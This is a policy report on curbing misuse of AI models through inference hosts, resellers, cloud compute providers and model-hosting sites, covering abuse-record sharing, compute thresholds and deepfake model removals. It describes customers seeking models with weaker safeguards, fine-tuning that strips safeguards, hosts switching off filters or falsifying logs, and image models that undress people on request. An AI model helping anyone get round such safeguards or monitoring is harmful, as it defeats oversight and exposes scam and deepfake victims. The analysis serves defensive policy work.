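Customers do look for the weakest controls. Zhipu's researchers first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, then gave up and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. The life-science platform redirected its biology questions for the same reason. These customers had to change models, but changing hosts is easier because the model stays the same and the customer's software needs little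 adjustment. An aggregator can even switch hosts automatically based on price and availability, the same way carriers choose the next company on a call's route.

Companies that host AI models have different published policies on storing customers' requests and the models' answers. In 2025, Fireworks AI promised not to store either for open models unless the customer opted in. Groq stored neither by default, but could keep them for up to 30 days when investigating errors or suspected abuse. DeepInfra kept them only in memory while the model was working, apart from small samples that it might log for debugging or security. All three companies prohibited illegal uses, so in practice they differed in how easily they could discover such uses.

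Customers have good reasons to want nothing stored, particularly if they handle medical or legal records. But if the police bring a scam email to a host that stores nothing, the host has no text to compare it with. Its billing records show which accounts used the model and how much, but not what they wrote. Groq's exception for suspected abuse is a sensible compromise, though it works only if something arouses suspicion while the customer is still active.

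Ansari rated 20 possible controls on models in use and found that 15 are based on technology already in commercial service. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. More importantly, Ansari found that these 15 controls are ready only if the user is no more than moderately skilled and the company running the model cooperates, since an uncooperative host could turn them off.

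Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, can also remove the safeguards built into an open-weight model. A host's account checks and separate filters can still work afterward, so hosts are worth regulating even when the models they serve have no working safeguards. However, a rule for American hosts would lead some customers to switch to foreign hosts.

### What an AI traceback would need

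Since a scam email has no equivalent of a call's numbers and time, a system for AI companies would have to begin at the other end, with accounts that a provider has already caught, and ask which other companies have the same customer. It would need four things:

1. A common abuse record. This might contain payment details, email domains, network addresses, dates of use and a short description of what the customer did. Throwaway emails and virtual cards go stale quickly, but the networks behind them last longer. Anthropic connected one reseller, which served more than a dozen customers, to an account farm it had already banned because both used the same proxies.
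2. A duty to answer. A provider that finds abuse coming from a reseller would ask whose request it was, and the reseller would have to reply by a fixed deadline. Resellers would need to keep enough records to do so.
3. A register of resellers and hosts, with a penalty for being removed. Providers could refuse to supply an unlisted reseller. An unlisted host needs no supplier of answers, since it has the model, so the pressure would have to come from whoever supplies its computers.
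4. Legal cover for sharing the records, including clear limits on what companies may share.

AI companies already do some of this voluntarily. The closest equivalent to the Industry Traceback Group is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But it cannot compel anyone to respond to its inquiries, and its members are large companies, so it leaves out the small hosts and resellers that most need monitoring.

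Companies also share information with one another directly. Anthropic told the other providers in the dating-app case how the studio was using their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps got past store reviews. Public reports help too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how one of Anthropic's reports let OpenAI link an operation to an earlier ban. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that malicious operations may use different models at different stages, so one company often sees only part of an operation.

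Public reports are slow. Anthropic published the life-science case about four months after the first bans, long after the operator had returned. The September advisory called for more information sharing between companies and governments, but did not require anyone to reply to a request.

### The antitrust dispute of autumn 2026

Antitrust law makes competitors wary of agreements with one another. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bipartisan bill that would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to put an exemption into the annual defense bill.

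By then the argument had shifted to a much bigger request. AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging," quoted in that headline, implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

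Subscribers also sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers their claim that the four companies harmed paying customers by coordinating to slow development.

A shared list of fraudulent accounts is a much smaller antitrust concern than a joint slowdown, because it needn't reveal prices or product plans and doesn't hold back anyone's research. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller describes several routes to joint safety work and argues that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered a question about coordinated slowdowns opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

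An agreement among AI companies to ban the same customers would be riskier, because antitrust law can treat a joint refusal to deal as a boycott. The companies could avoid this by dividing the work as the phone industry does between the traceback group and the FCC. They would share evidence, each provider would make its own decision, and a public agency would decide on any ban meant to bind all of them. Guidance approving this arrangement might protect companies nearly as well as an exemption, but it would not stop a banned customer from suing over privacy or breach of contract.

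### Privacy, wrongful bans and small users

A log of AI requests reveals far more than a call record. Storing more of these logs to catch a few criminals puts everyone else's private information at risk from thieves, careless staff and broad police demands. Some resellers already save their customers' conversations without telling them and sell them as training data. Anthropic argues that providers need to retain at least some data to identify misuse of the most sensitive abilities. That argument is much weaker for ordinary writing and coding.

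Wrongful bans are hard to avoid because malicious customers are rare. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 1,000 of them malicious, and its software flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. Human investigators can correct many of these errors, but a provider that bans automatically would cut off thousands of innocent customers. If providers shared a list of banned customers, each mistake would spread to the others. A small software firm that loses access to every major model may have to close, whereas someone who loses one phone account can go to another carrier.

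In the September advisory, the agencies propose that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, as The Next Web points out. This would make mistakes even harder to correct, because an innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing there was a decision to appeal. Fairer rules would require notice and a quick review by someone other than the employee who made the decision, with exceptions where a warning would ruin a criminal investigation.

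Stricter identity checks would most burden people with unusual or missing documents and independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them. Programs for vetted users tend to favor universities and large companies, but affiliation is weak evidence of harmless intent, since several of the people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists at credible institutions. Small hosts would also have reason to complain if the largest AI companies, which compete with them, ran the register and decided who stayed on it.

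Providers can make identity checks less burdensome by matching them to the use. Someone who wants help with a cover letter shouldn't need to show a passport, but a request to automate thousands of conversations or work on dangerous viruses can justify asking for one. Most small users would be unaffected, though scammers could still get through if their individual requests looked harmless.

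## Cloud companies that rent out computing power

A scammer banned by every inference host can still download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips. The scammer, rather than the cloud company, then decides whether the model has filters. Some inference hosts also rent their chips from cloud companies, so a cloud company could shut down a careless host as well as a lone scammer if it knew which customers they were.

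Most proposals to involve cloud companies in AI regulation were meant to identify who was training the most powerful new models, rather than to limit misuse. Their thresholds and the laws that followed reflect that purpose.

### Checking customers as banks do

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government make cloud companies check their largest customers, much as banks check account holders. The checks would apply to customers whose rented chips could perform more than a set number of arithmetic operations in total. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so they can estimate this number from an invoice without looking at what the customer ran. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the number used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model that cost an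 estimated $50 million to train.

For customers above that level, a cloud would have to:

- collect the company's registration papers and the names of its directors, and identify everyone who controls it or owns at least 25%
- compare these details with government registries and with sanctions and export-control lists
- ask what the computing power is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets it
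- watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose
- report customers who match a high-risk profile, for example because nobody can tell where their money comes from
- keep records of the customers it served and those it refused

The list resembles the FCC's proposed checks on upstream carriers, but would apply to far fewer companies. Egan and Heim expected almost every customer to be either far below the threshold or well above it. Orders well above it usually go through a sales team, so the cloud company knows about them in advance. For other orders, the company could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

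Banking also shows how such rules can fail. For more than a decade after the Bank Secrecy Act took effect, regulators did not enforce its reporting duties and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers responded by splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is called structuring. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among several cloud companies.

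To catch this, cloud companies would need to compare customer lists, which raises the same antitrust worries that AI providers have about sharing abuse records. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what cloud companies may share. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others.

Egan and Heim did not design the scheme to catch ordinary misuse. It does not cover running finished models, and they acknowledged that some models needing little computing power already raised concerns about hacking and biochemical weapons. Other safeguards would have to address those concerns.

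### Four roles for a cloud

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expanded the idea into four roles in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The table gives their view of what was technically feasible in 2024 and adds the nearest equivalent in the phone network.

| Role | What the cloud would do | Feasible in 2024? | Nearest phone control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect customers' models and data from theft | Against opportunistic thieves, but not against expert state hackers | None |
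| Record-keeping | Store customers' identities and usage for later investigations | Yes, and clouds already do much of it | Call records used in traceback |
| Verifying | Confirm who the customer is and whether the work matches what the customer declared | Probably, for identity and the broad type of work, but not for details of code or data | Customer checks and attestation |
| Enforcing | Restrict a customer's computing power or cut it off | Yes for a whole account, but not for one particular model | Refusing a removed carrier's calls |

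Record-keeping is probably the most useful of the four against misuse. If police trace an attack on a hospital to a cloud company's internet address at a certain time, the company's records can show which customer was renting the machine, much as a carrier's billing records identify who sent a call. But if someone writes a scam email on a rented machine and sends it from an ordinary email account, investigators looking at the email have no reason to suspect that a cloud company was involved.

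Cloud companies would also need supervision. Some leading AI developers own their data centers, as Google does, or have close financial ties to a cloud company, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licenses for the cloud companies themselves. Cloud companies also earn the same for an hour of computing time whether they sell it to a scammer or anyone else, so like phone carriers, they have a reason not to look too closely.

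### What a cloud can see without reading customers' data

A cloud company typically holds a customer's name, billing address, card details and internet addresses, much of which a dishonest customer can falsify. It also records which chips the customer rented and for how long. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the company measures usage itself to calculate the bill. To keep its equipment running, the company monitors power use and the traffic between machines, and some companies also record how busy each chip is. A customer can disguise these patterns, but doing so would probably slow the work.

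The patterns can show what kind of work is running. Training a leading model in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little to or from the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using technical measurements alone. They caution that researchers mostly generated the test data by running the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a commercial cloud. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent company to the government.

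This software would be of little use against fraud even if it were more accurate. Suppose a hospital and a scammer each rent eight chips for a week and run the same open-weight model, the hospital to draft letters to patients and the scammer to impersonate the patients' banks. Their bills, power use and network traffic could look almost identical. The cloud company would have to read the text to tell them apart, and cloud contracts generally forbid this unless the customer agrees, the law requires it, or the company needs access to keep its systems working.

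Some cloud companies now offer confidential computing, in which the chip isolates a customer's work so that even the company can't read it. Heim and colleagues hope to use the same hardware for oversight. For instance, a developer could prove that it had run a required safety test without revealing its model. This would help customers who want to prove something about their work, but a scammer could use the privacy without proving anything.

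### The law, from customer checks to chip exports

The US government first considered identity checks for cloud customers as a way to fight hacking, and later added large-scale AI training. Its most recent rule deals mainly with China:

- 2021: President Trump orders the Commerce Department to make clouds verify who is opening accounts, because hackers rent servers too.
- October 2023: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tells the department to make clouds report foreign customers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.
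- January 2024: The department proposes rules to carry out both ideas.
- January 2025: Trump, back in office, revokes Biden's order.
- January 2026: A rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China on conditions. One is that the recipient runs "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.
- November 19, 2026: A rule on data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies takes effect.

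#### The proposal of January 2024

The proposal would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners, and to report large training runs by foreign customers. The government could have ordered these companies to restrict or close an account, or all accounts from a particular country, after a pattern of malicious hacking. But the government would have had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later. The proposal also did not cover American customers.

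A federal advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticized the idea of checking every foreign customer. It considered the checks ineffective against hackers, intrusive, and bad for American cloud companies competing abroad. Its doubts about stopping hackers seem fair, since a stolen identity can pass a basic check, as has happened with the robocall registry.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version. Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order, so they could in principle return.

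#### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies need a US license to buy the most advanced AI chips based on American technology, but they could rent the same chips in data centers in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricts these rentals by regulating the chips, because the bureau controls exports rather than cloud accounts.

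Chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The main license duties are these:

- An exporter or reseller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to such companies.
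- A data center that begins supplying them after it has received the chips needs a license too.
- A data center that was already supplying them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".
- Separately, exporting these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

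Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Data centers are counted together if they are networked to work as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by spreading chips among several buildings. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks.

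If a foreign company helps others evade the rule, the bureau threatens to add it to the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, or to ban exports to it temporarily. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, willful violations can also bring prison terms of up to 20 years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this had never happened before with one of the bureau's rules (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

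There may also be a dispute over data centers that served Chinese companies before November. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told genuine operators that they could keep using chips they already had. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

The rule is poorly targeted as a measure against misuse because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it rents, not on how it uses that power. A Chinese university spin-off studying proteins could be covered, while a fraudster of any nationality who rents eight chips would be far below the limit.

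### Why training thresholds miss misuse

When a model writes text, it produces one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). For each token it uses nearly every parameter once, in one multiplication and one addition, so the work comes to about two operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about this many operations to generate a million tokens:

2 × 70 billion × 1 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁷

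This leaves out some smaller computations, such as reading the request. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, enough for several thousand scam emails. The 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order was about 700 million times the computation needed to generate a million tokens. A scammer who generated that many every day would take almost two million years to reach it.

Fine-tuning needs more work per token, usually estimated at six operations per parameter, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust each parameter. Someone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards or teach it a fraudster's style might use 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or ten million tokens. One pass through them would take 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is still about 24 million times higher.

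Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. At the same efficiency, the smaller jobs would take this long:

| Job with a 70-billion-parameter model | Operations | Time on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 11 chip-minutes |
| Fine-tune on ten million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.4 chip-hours |
| Reach the reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 130 million chip-hours |

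In practice the first job would take longer, because generating text usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does. Even if it took ten times as long, it would be a tiny charge on a cloud bill.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A limit low enough to cover the scammer would also cover almost every business that uses a language model, which is why Egan and Heim rejected a threshold that covered all AI models. The November rule's limit of 760 H100s is much lower than a training threshold, but still far more than a scam needs.

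Ansari reviewed training thresholds in the European Union, the United States and Britain, and found that none imposed duties on running models. That includes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of Biden's. Ansari adds that a developer can get a highly capable model without crossing such thresholds by fine-tuning an existing model or letting a smaller one use much more computing power on each answer. In Ansari's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times.

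### Controls on models that are already running

If the threshold misses misuse, regulators could turn to controls that operate while a model is running. Ansari rated twenty of these in a taxonomy published in September 2026, and they fall into three groups. Six monitor what a system does, for example by counting tokens or identifying accounts. Seven verify that the monitoring can be trusted, for example with a cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. The other seven, which include output filters, usage caps and an off switch, enforce limits.

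Ansari rated each control by how close it was to practical use, choosing the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The evidence came from the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter look at Amazon:

- The fifteen with a technical basis already in commercial use included all seven enforcement controls.
- Two were likely to need two or three years. One was running a model inside confidential-computing hardware that can prove which model it is.
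- Two had basic research behind them but still lacked key components, which might take five to ten years.
- One, measuring the energy used by each request, was speculative.

A control with a commercial basis may still fail against someone trying to defeat it. Ansari therefore tested each control against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of ability with four roles: the model's developer, the company running it, its user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. Ansari considered 154 of the 240 combinations of control and adversary relevant. Adding up the published ratings shows that the controls were adequate in 38 of these (about a quarter), partly adequate in 68 and inadequate in 48.

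No control was adequate against a highly capable, state-level organization that runs the model itself, because it can switch off a filter or falsify a log. Fine-tuning also defeats enforcement controls built into the model, but not external controls such as account bans.

Even these ratings are too high for clouds, because the evidence comes from companies that serve models, not ones that rent out bare chips. A chip-rental company has no outputs to filter or requests to count. It could use only a few of the fifteen controls, mainly those that identify an account, limit its usage or shut it down. It would also face the cases in which Ansari's ratings are weakest, because its customer runs the model.

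### How clouds compare with gateway carriers

Cloud companies have some of the features that make gateway carriers useful to regulators. The market for large-scale computing is concentrated, and Egan and Heim report that American technology companies own most of the world's large data centers. A cloud company can also cut off a customer at any moment, which is impossible with a chip that has already been exported. Egan and Heim therefore preferred targeted controls on cloud access to a complete ban on Chinese customers. A ban might also have pushed those customers toward cloud companies outside American oversight.

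The United States can put pressure even on foreign cloud companies, because they need chips based on American technology to offer the best computing power, much as foreign carriers need a gateway carrier to reach American phones. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would get advanced chips only if they supervised their cloud companies. The November rule goes some way in that direction by threatening countries that tolerate evasion.

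But the pressure is weaker than in the phone network. A carrier that the FCC removes from its database loses its connections within days, while a data center that loses access to new American chips can keep using the ones it has. The penalty hurts a company that plans to expand but may not worry one that has all the chips it needs.

Misuse also requires far less equipment than the rules were designed for. The largest clouds have lawyers and fraud teams, but a scammer can rent the few chips needed by the hour from a small company. Such companies resemble the small internet carriers with online sign-up that let so many robocalls into the network. If strict checks applied only to the big clouds, scammers could simply use the small ones. Extending the checks to every company that rents out chips would require a register much like the FCC's, and regulators could expect false filings and shell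 companies in it too.

A foreign cloud company can ignore such a register if it buys its chips elsewhere or already has enough. Scam emails written on its machines also don't have to pass through any equivalent of a gateway carrier.

Inspecting customers' work more closely would help, but it would seriously intrude on their privacy, because companies keep medical records, payrolls and trade secrets on rented machines. Reporting foreign customers to the US government would raise further privacy problems. Europe's highest court has already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would share some information with the US government.

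Egan and Heim briefly suggest combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that every cloud customer would get a light identity check and only the largest would face a full investigation. This may be the most promising idea for limiting misuse, for which the light check matters more than the full investigation. Cloud companies could also be required to keep a record of who rented each machine and answer official requests within a day, as phone carriers must. This would cost fairly little, since they already hold most of the records, and they would not have to read customers' content. It would help investigators who start with a server's address, but not those who have only a scam email, and it would not affect anyone who runs the model on a home computer.

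## Websites that distribute open-weight models

To run an open-weight model, on a rented machine or at home, people first need the model file, which usually comes from a model-hosting site. Hugging Face, the dominant site, held over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report by the research group AI Forensics. Civitai is smaller and specializes in models that make images. These sites receive a file before the public can download it, so they can refuse to host it, much as an originating carrier can refuse a call.

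### How a model reaches its users

A developer uploads a model's parameters and writes a page that describes the model and often shows samples of its output. A license sets the terms of use. Other people download the parameters and run the model, and some train it further and upload their own versions.

Altering an image model used to take a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes much less, because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The extra parameters are stored in a small separate file, also called a LoRA, which users load together with the original model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making a LoRA that imitates a particular person can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

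A hosting site can do something at each stage:

| Stage | What the site can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Verify who the uploader is and scan the file | A scan can find malicious code, but the parameters are only numbers and do not reveal the model's purpose |
| Model page | Check the name, description and samples | The uploader can call the file "Test model" |
| License | Require terms that forbid abuse | Abusers ignore them |
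| Download | Make users identify themselves and wait for approval | An approved user can pass the file on |
| Altered versions | Record which model each one derives from | The uploader may not name the original |
| Copies elsewhere | Delete its own copy and warn other sites | The other sites may do nothing |

A site has to run a model to find out what it can do, and doing this for millions of files would be expensive. The results can also be ambiguous, because a general image editor can restore a wedding photograph or create a fake nude of a classmate, depending on the request.

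Hugging Face also lets visitors run models in their browsers, through demos called Spaces. Users write the code for a Space but Hugging Face supplies the computers, so it acts as an inference host and could filter every request. Bouchaud and Semenzin had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the request. The researchers also asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated test picture, and seven did.

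They then set up their own Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error. In one week, these Spaces received 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Most of the sexual requests (83%) were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture. The researchers could have missed a filter that Hugging Face applied outside the code they read, but any such filter had let these requests through. The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That is doubtful, since a user who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and each version would count as a different request.

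*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's commissioner for children took the findings to the European Commission, Arcom (the media regulator) and Pharos (the police service for reporting illegal content).

### What the sites forbid

Hugging Face bans sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it shows. Its position on other models of real people is less clear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against any content published without such consent, which would cover nearly every celebrity model. But in July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that nothing in the policy explicitly forbade them. According to ConductAtlas, which keeps a record of companies' policies, as of May 2026 users must also take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that someone could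 use to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can delete files and suspend accounts, and users can complain by email.

Civitai has a simpler and much stricter rule that bans any model imitating a real person, whatever the purpose. The site also scans for celebrities' likenesses. The programming site GitHub judges a project by its context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. That works against people who advertise an undressing tool, but less well against those who post one without comment.

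The main Chinese site is Alibaba's ModelScope, which holds around 170,000 models according to China Policy. Chinese rules in force since January 2023 require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. These rules may not cover a site that only distributes files. Chinese developers also use American sites. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Moonshot put the full weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face in July 2026. An American order to remove such a model would not bind ModelScope.

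A strict policy achieves little if nobody enforces it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes how Hugging Face hosted dozens of models for making pornography of female celebrities. Their file names were explicit, so a simple keyword search could have found them.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the models depict people with small followings, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

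The researchers also examined 15,349 versions of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They judged about 2,080 to be imitations of real people, 1,884 of them on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. Of these imitations, 96% were of women.

These counts do not show how many of the models were used to make sexual images. The researchers did not run any of them, for ethical reasons. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had "nude", but uploaders had a reason to be discreet because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people. In practice, Civitai applied the ban to the samples on a model's page rather than to what the model could produce, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest samples.

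Civitai closed this loophole in 2025, when it was about to lose its ability to take credit cards:

- **April:** Civitai bans depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stops users from earning money on content that imitates real people and makes it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.
- **May 22:** It announces that it will remove every model and image of a real person.
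- **May 23:** Card payments stop, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* had reported they would.
- **July:** Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricts pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.
- **October:** Civitai gets card payments back through the payment company Stripe, but only on a separate site without sexual content, Civitai Green.

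Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the May removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cites the US Take It Down Act, which became law that week, and the EU's AI Act. The payment companies probably mattered more than the laws, because Civitai had to finish the removal within days to prepare for their service. When users asked why Civitai didn't reverse its earlier changes, which had failed to satisfy its old payment processor, it replied that doing so would end its talks with new processors.

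Civitai's payment company was the effective intermediary. Civitai needed it for every sale, much as a phone carrier needs other carriers for every call. The same pressure would not work on a site that sells nothing.

Pressure from payment companies also produced a very broad rule. Civitai's ban covers fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character looks like Harrison Ford. Two of the deleted models imitated Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock. No court or regulator ordered the deletions. Van Loo's warning about unaccountable private enforcers applies at least as well to payment companies as to phone carriers.

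Civitai presents the outcome as a success, and in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) it credits its improved moderation for the deal with Stripe. But it also plans a system called deCivitai, in which anyone could run their own Civitai community. If those communities took no card payments, the companies that forced the change in 2025 would have little influence over them.

### Where the deleted models went

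Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and other users organized to save the rest. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) had surveyed 221,304 of the site's files for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* and found that 33,804 imitated real people. They later gave 404 Media a list of the deleted models, which numbered at least 50,000. Using that list, the reporter found that users had put more than 5,000 of the models back online at Hugging Face by July 2025.

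The copies had names like "LORA", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users went instead to a separate archive site, which matched each deleted model to its new address. They could search by the model's name, its old web address or its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one number in a file almost certainly changes its hash.

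Hugging Face could use hashes too. It could compare every upload with the 50,000 on the list and reject exact copies, at very little cost. Uploaders could get around this by slightly altering their files, but they would at least have to alter each one.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined what was still circulating months later. Between January 27 and March 8, 2026, the researchers collected posts from a 4chan message board where people request and share fake sexual images. They gathered 4,216 working links to models, including 1,451 to models their publishers described as sexual. One public archive supplied 98.7% of these. Nearly all the models from the archive had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and the original site had deleted 63% of them at least once.

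The researchers counted only links that still worked, so their sample could not include models that had disappeared completely, and the 63% is not the share of deleted models that survive. Still, hundreds of deleted models remained easy to get. The reliance on one archive is more encouraging, since closing it would break almost all of these links, though its users could set up another.

Users are harder to track than files. The archivists' Discord channel had hundreds of members in July 2025, but that figure covers organizers and helpers rather than everyone who downloads a copy.

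### The law on model hosting

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from civil liability for what their users post. The protection does not cover federal crimes or content that the website helps create. The second exception could matter for a Space, where the site's own computers produce the image, but matters less for a file that a user uploaded.

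The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim can use the act to have a picture removed from a model's page, but the act does not clearly require the site to delete the model that made the picture, because a model is not itself a picture of anyone.

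*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal and places its strongest duties on the largest platforms. The paper found that most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU.

On December 2, 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that the ban covers both general image generators and specialized "nudifiers", unless they have adequate technical safeguards. Someone who modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as if it were a new system. The digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding the original developers responsible for every misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large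 companies.

This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but it only works if authorities can find whoever modified the model. A hosting site that verified its uploaders' identities could tell authorities who that was. The ban is easier to apply to a Space that digitally undresses people than to a LoRA file, which does nothing until someone loads it into other software.

National authorities enforce the ban. On its first day, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the biggest nudifier sites still online. Shultz and colleagues had proposed in October that the rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They want the law to require web hosts, payment providers, app stores and domain registrars to check whom they serve, and to create a British-style offense of failing to prevent abuse. Including payment providers would turn the private pressure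 on Civitai into a legal duty, ideally with clearer limits.

### Chinese models in American companies

Copies are hard to trace even when nobody is hiding them. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

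*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, the chairmen say this about foreign technology in general, and their main example is phone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace. They argue that AI is following the same pattern, but they estimate that replacing models would take "months of work".

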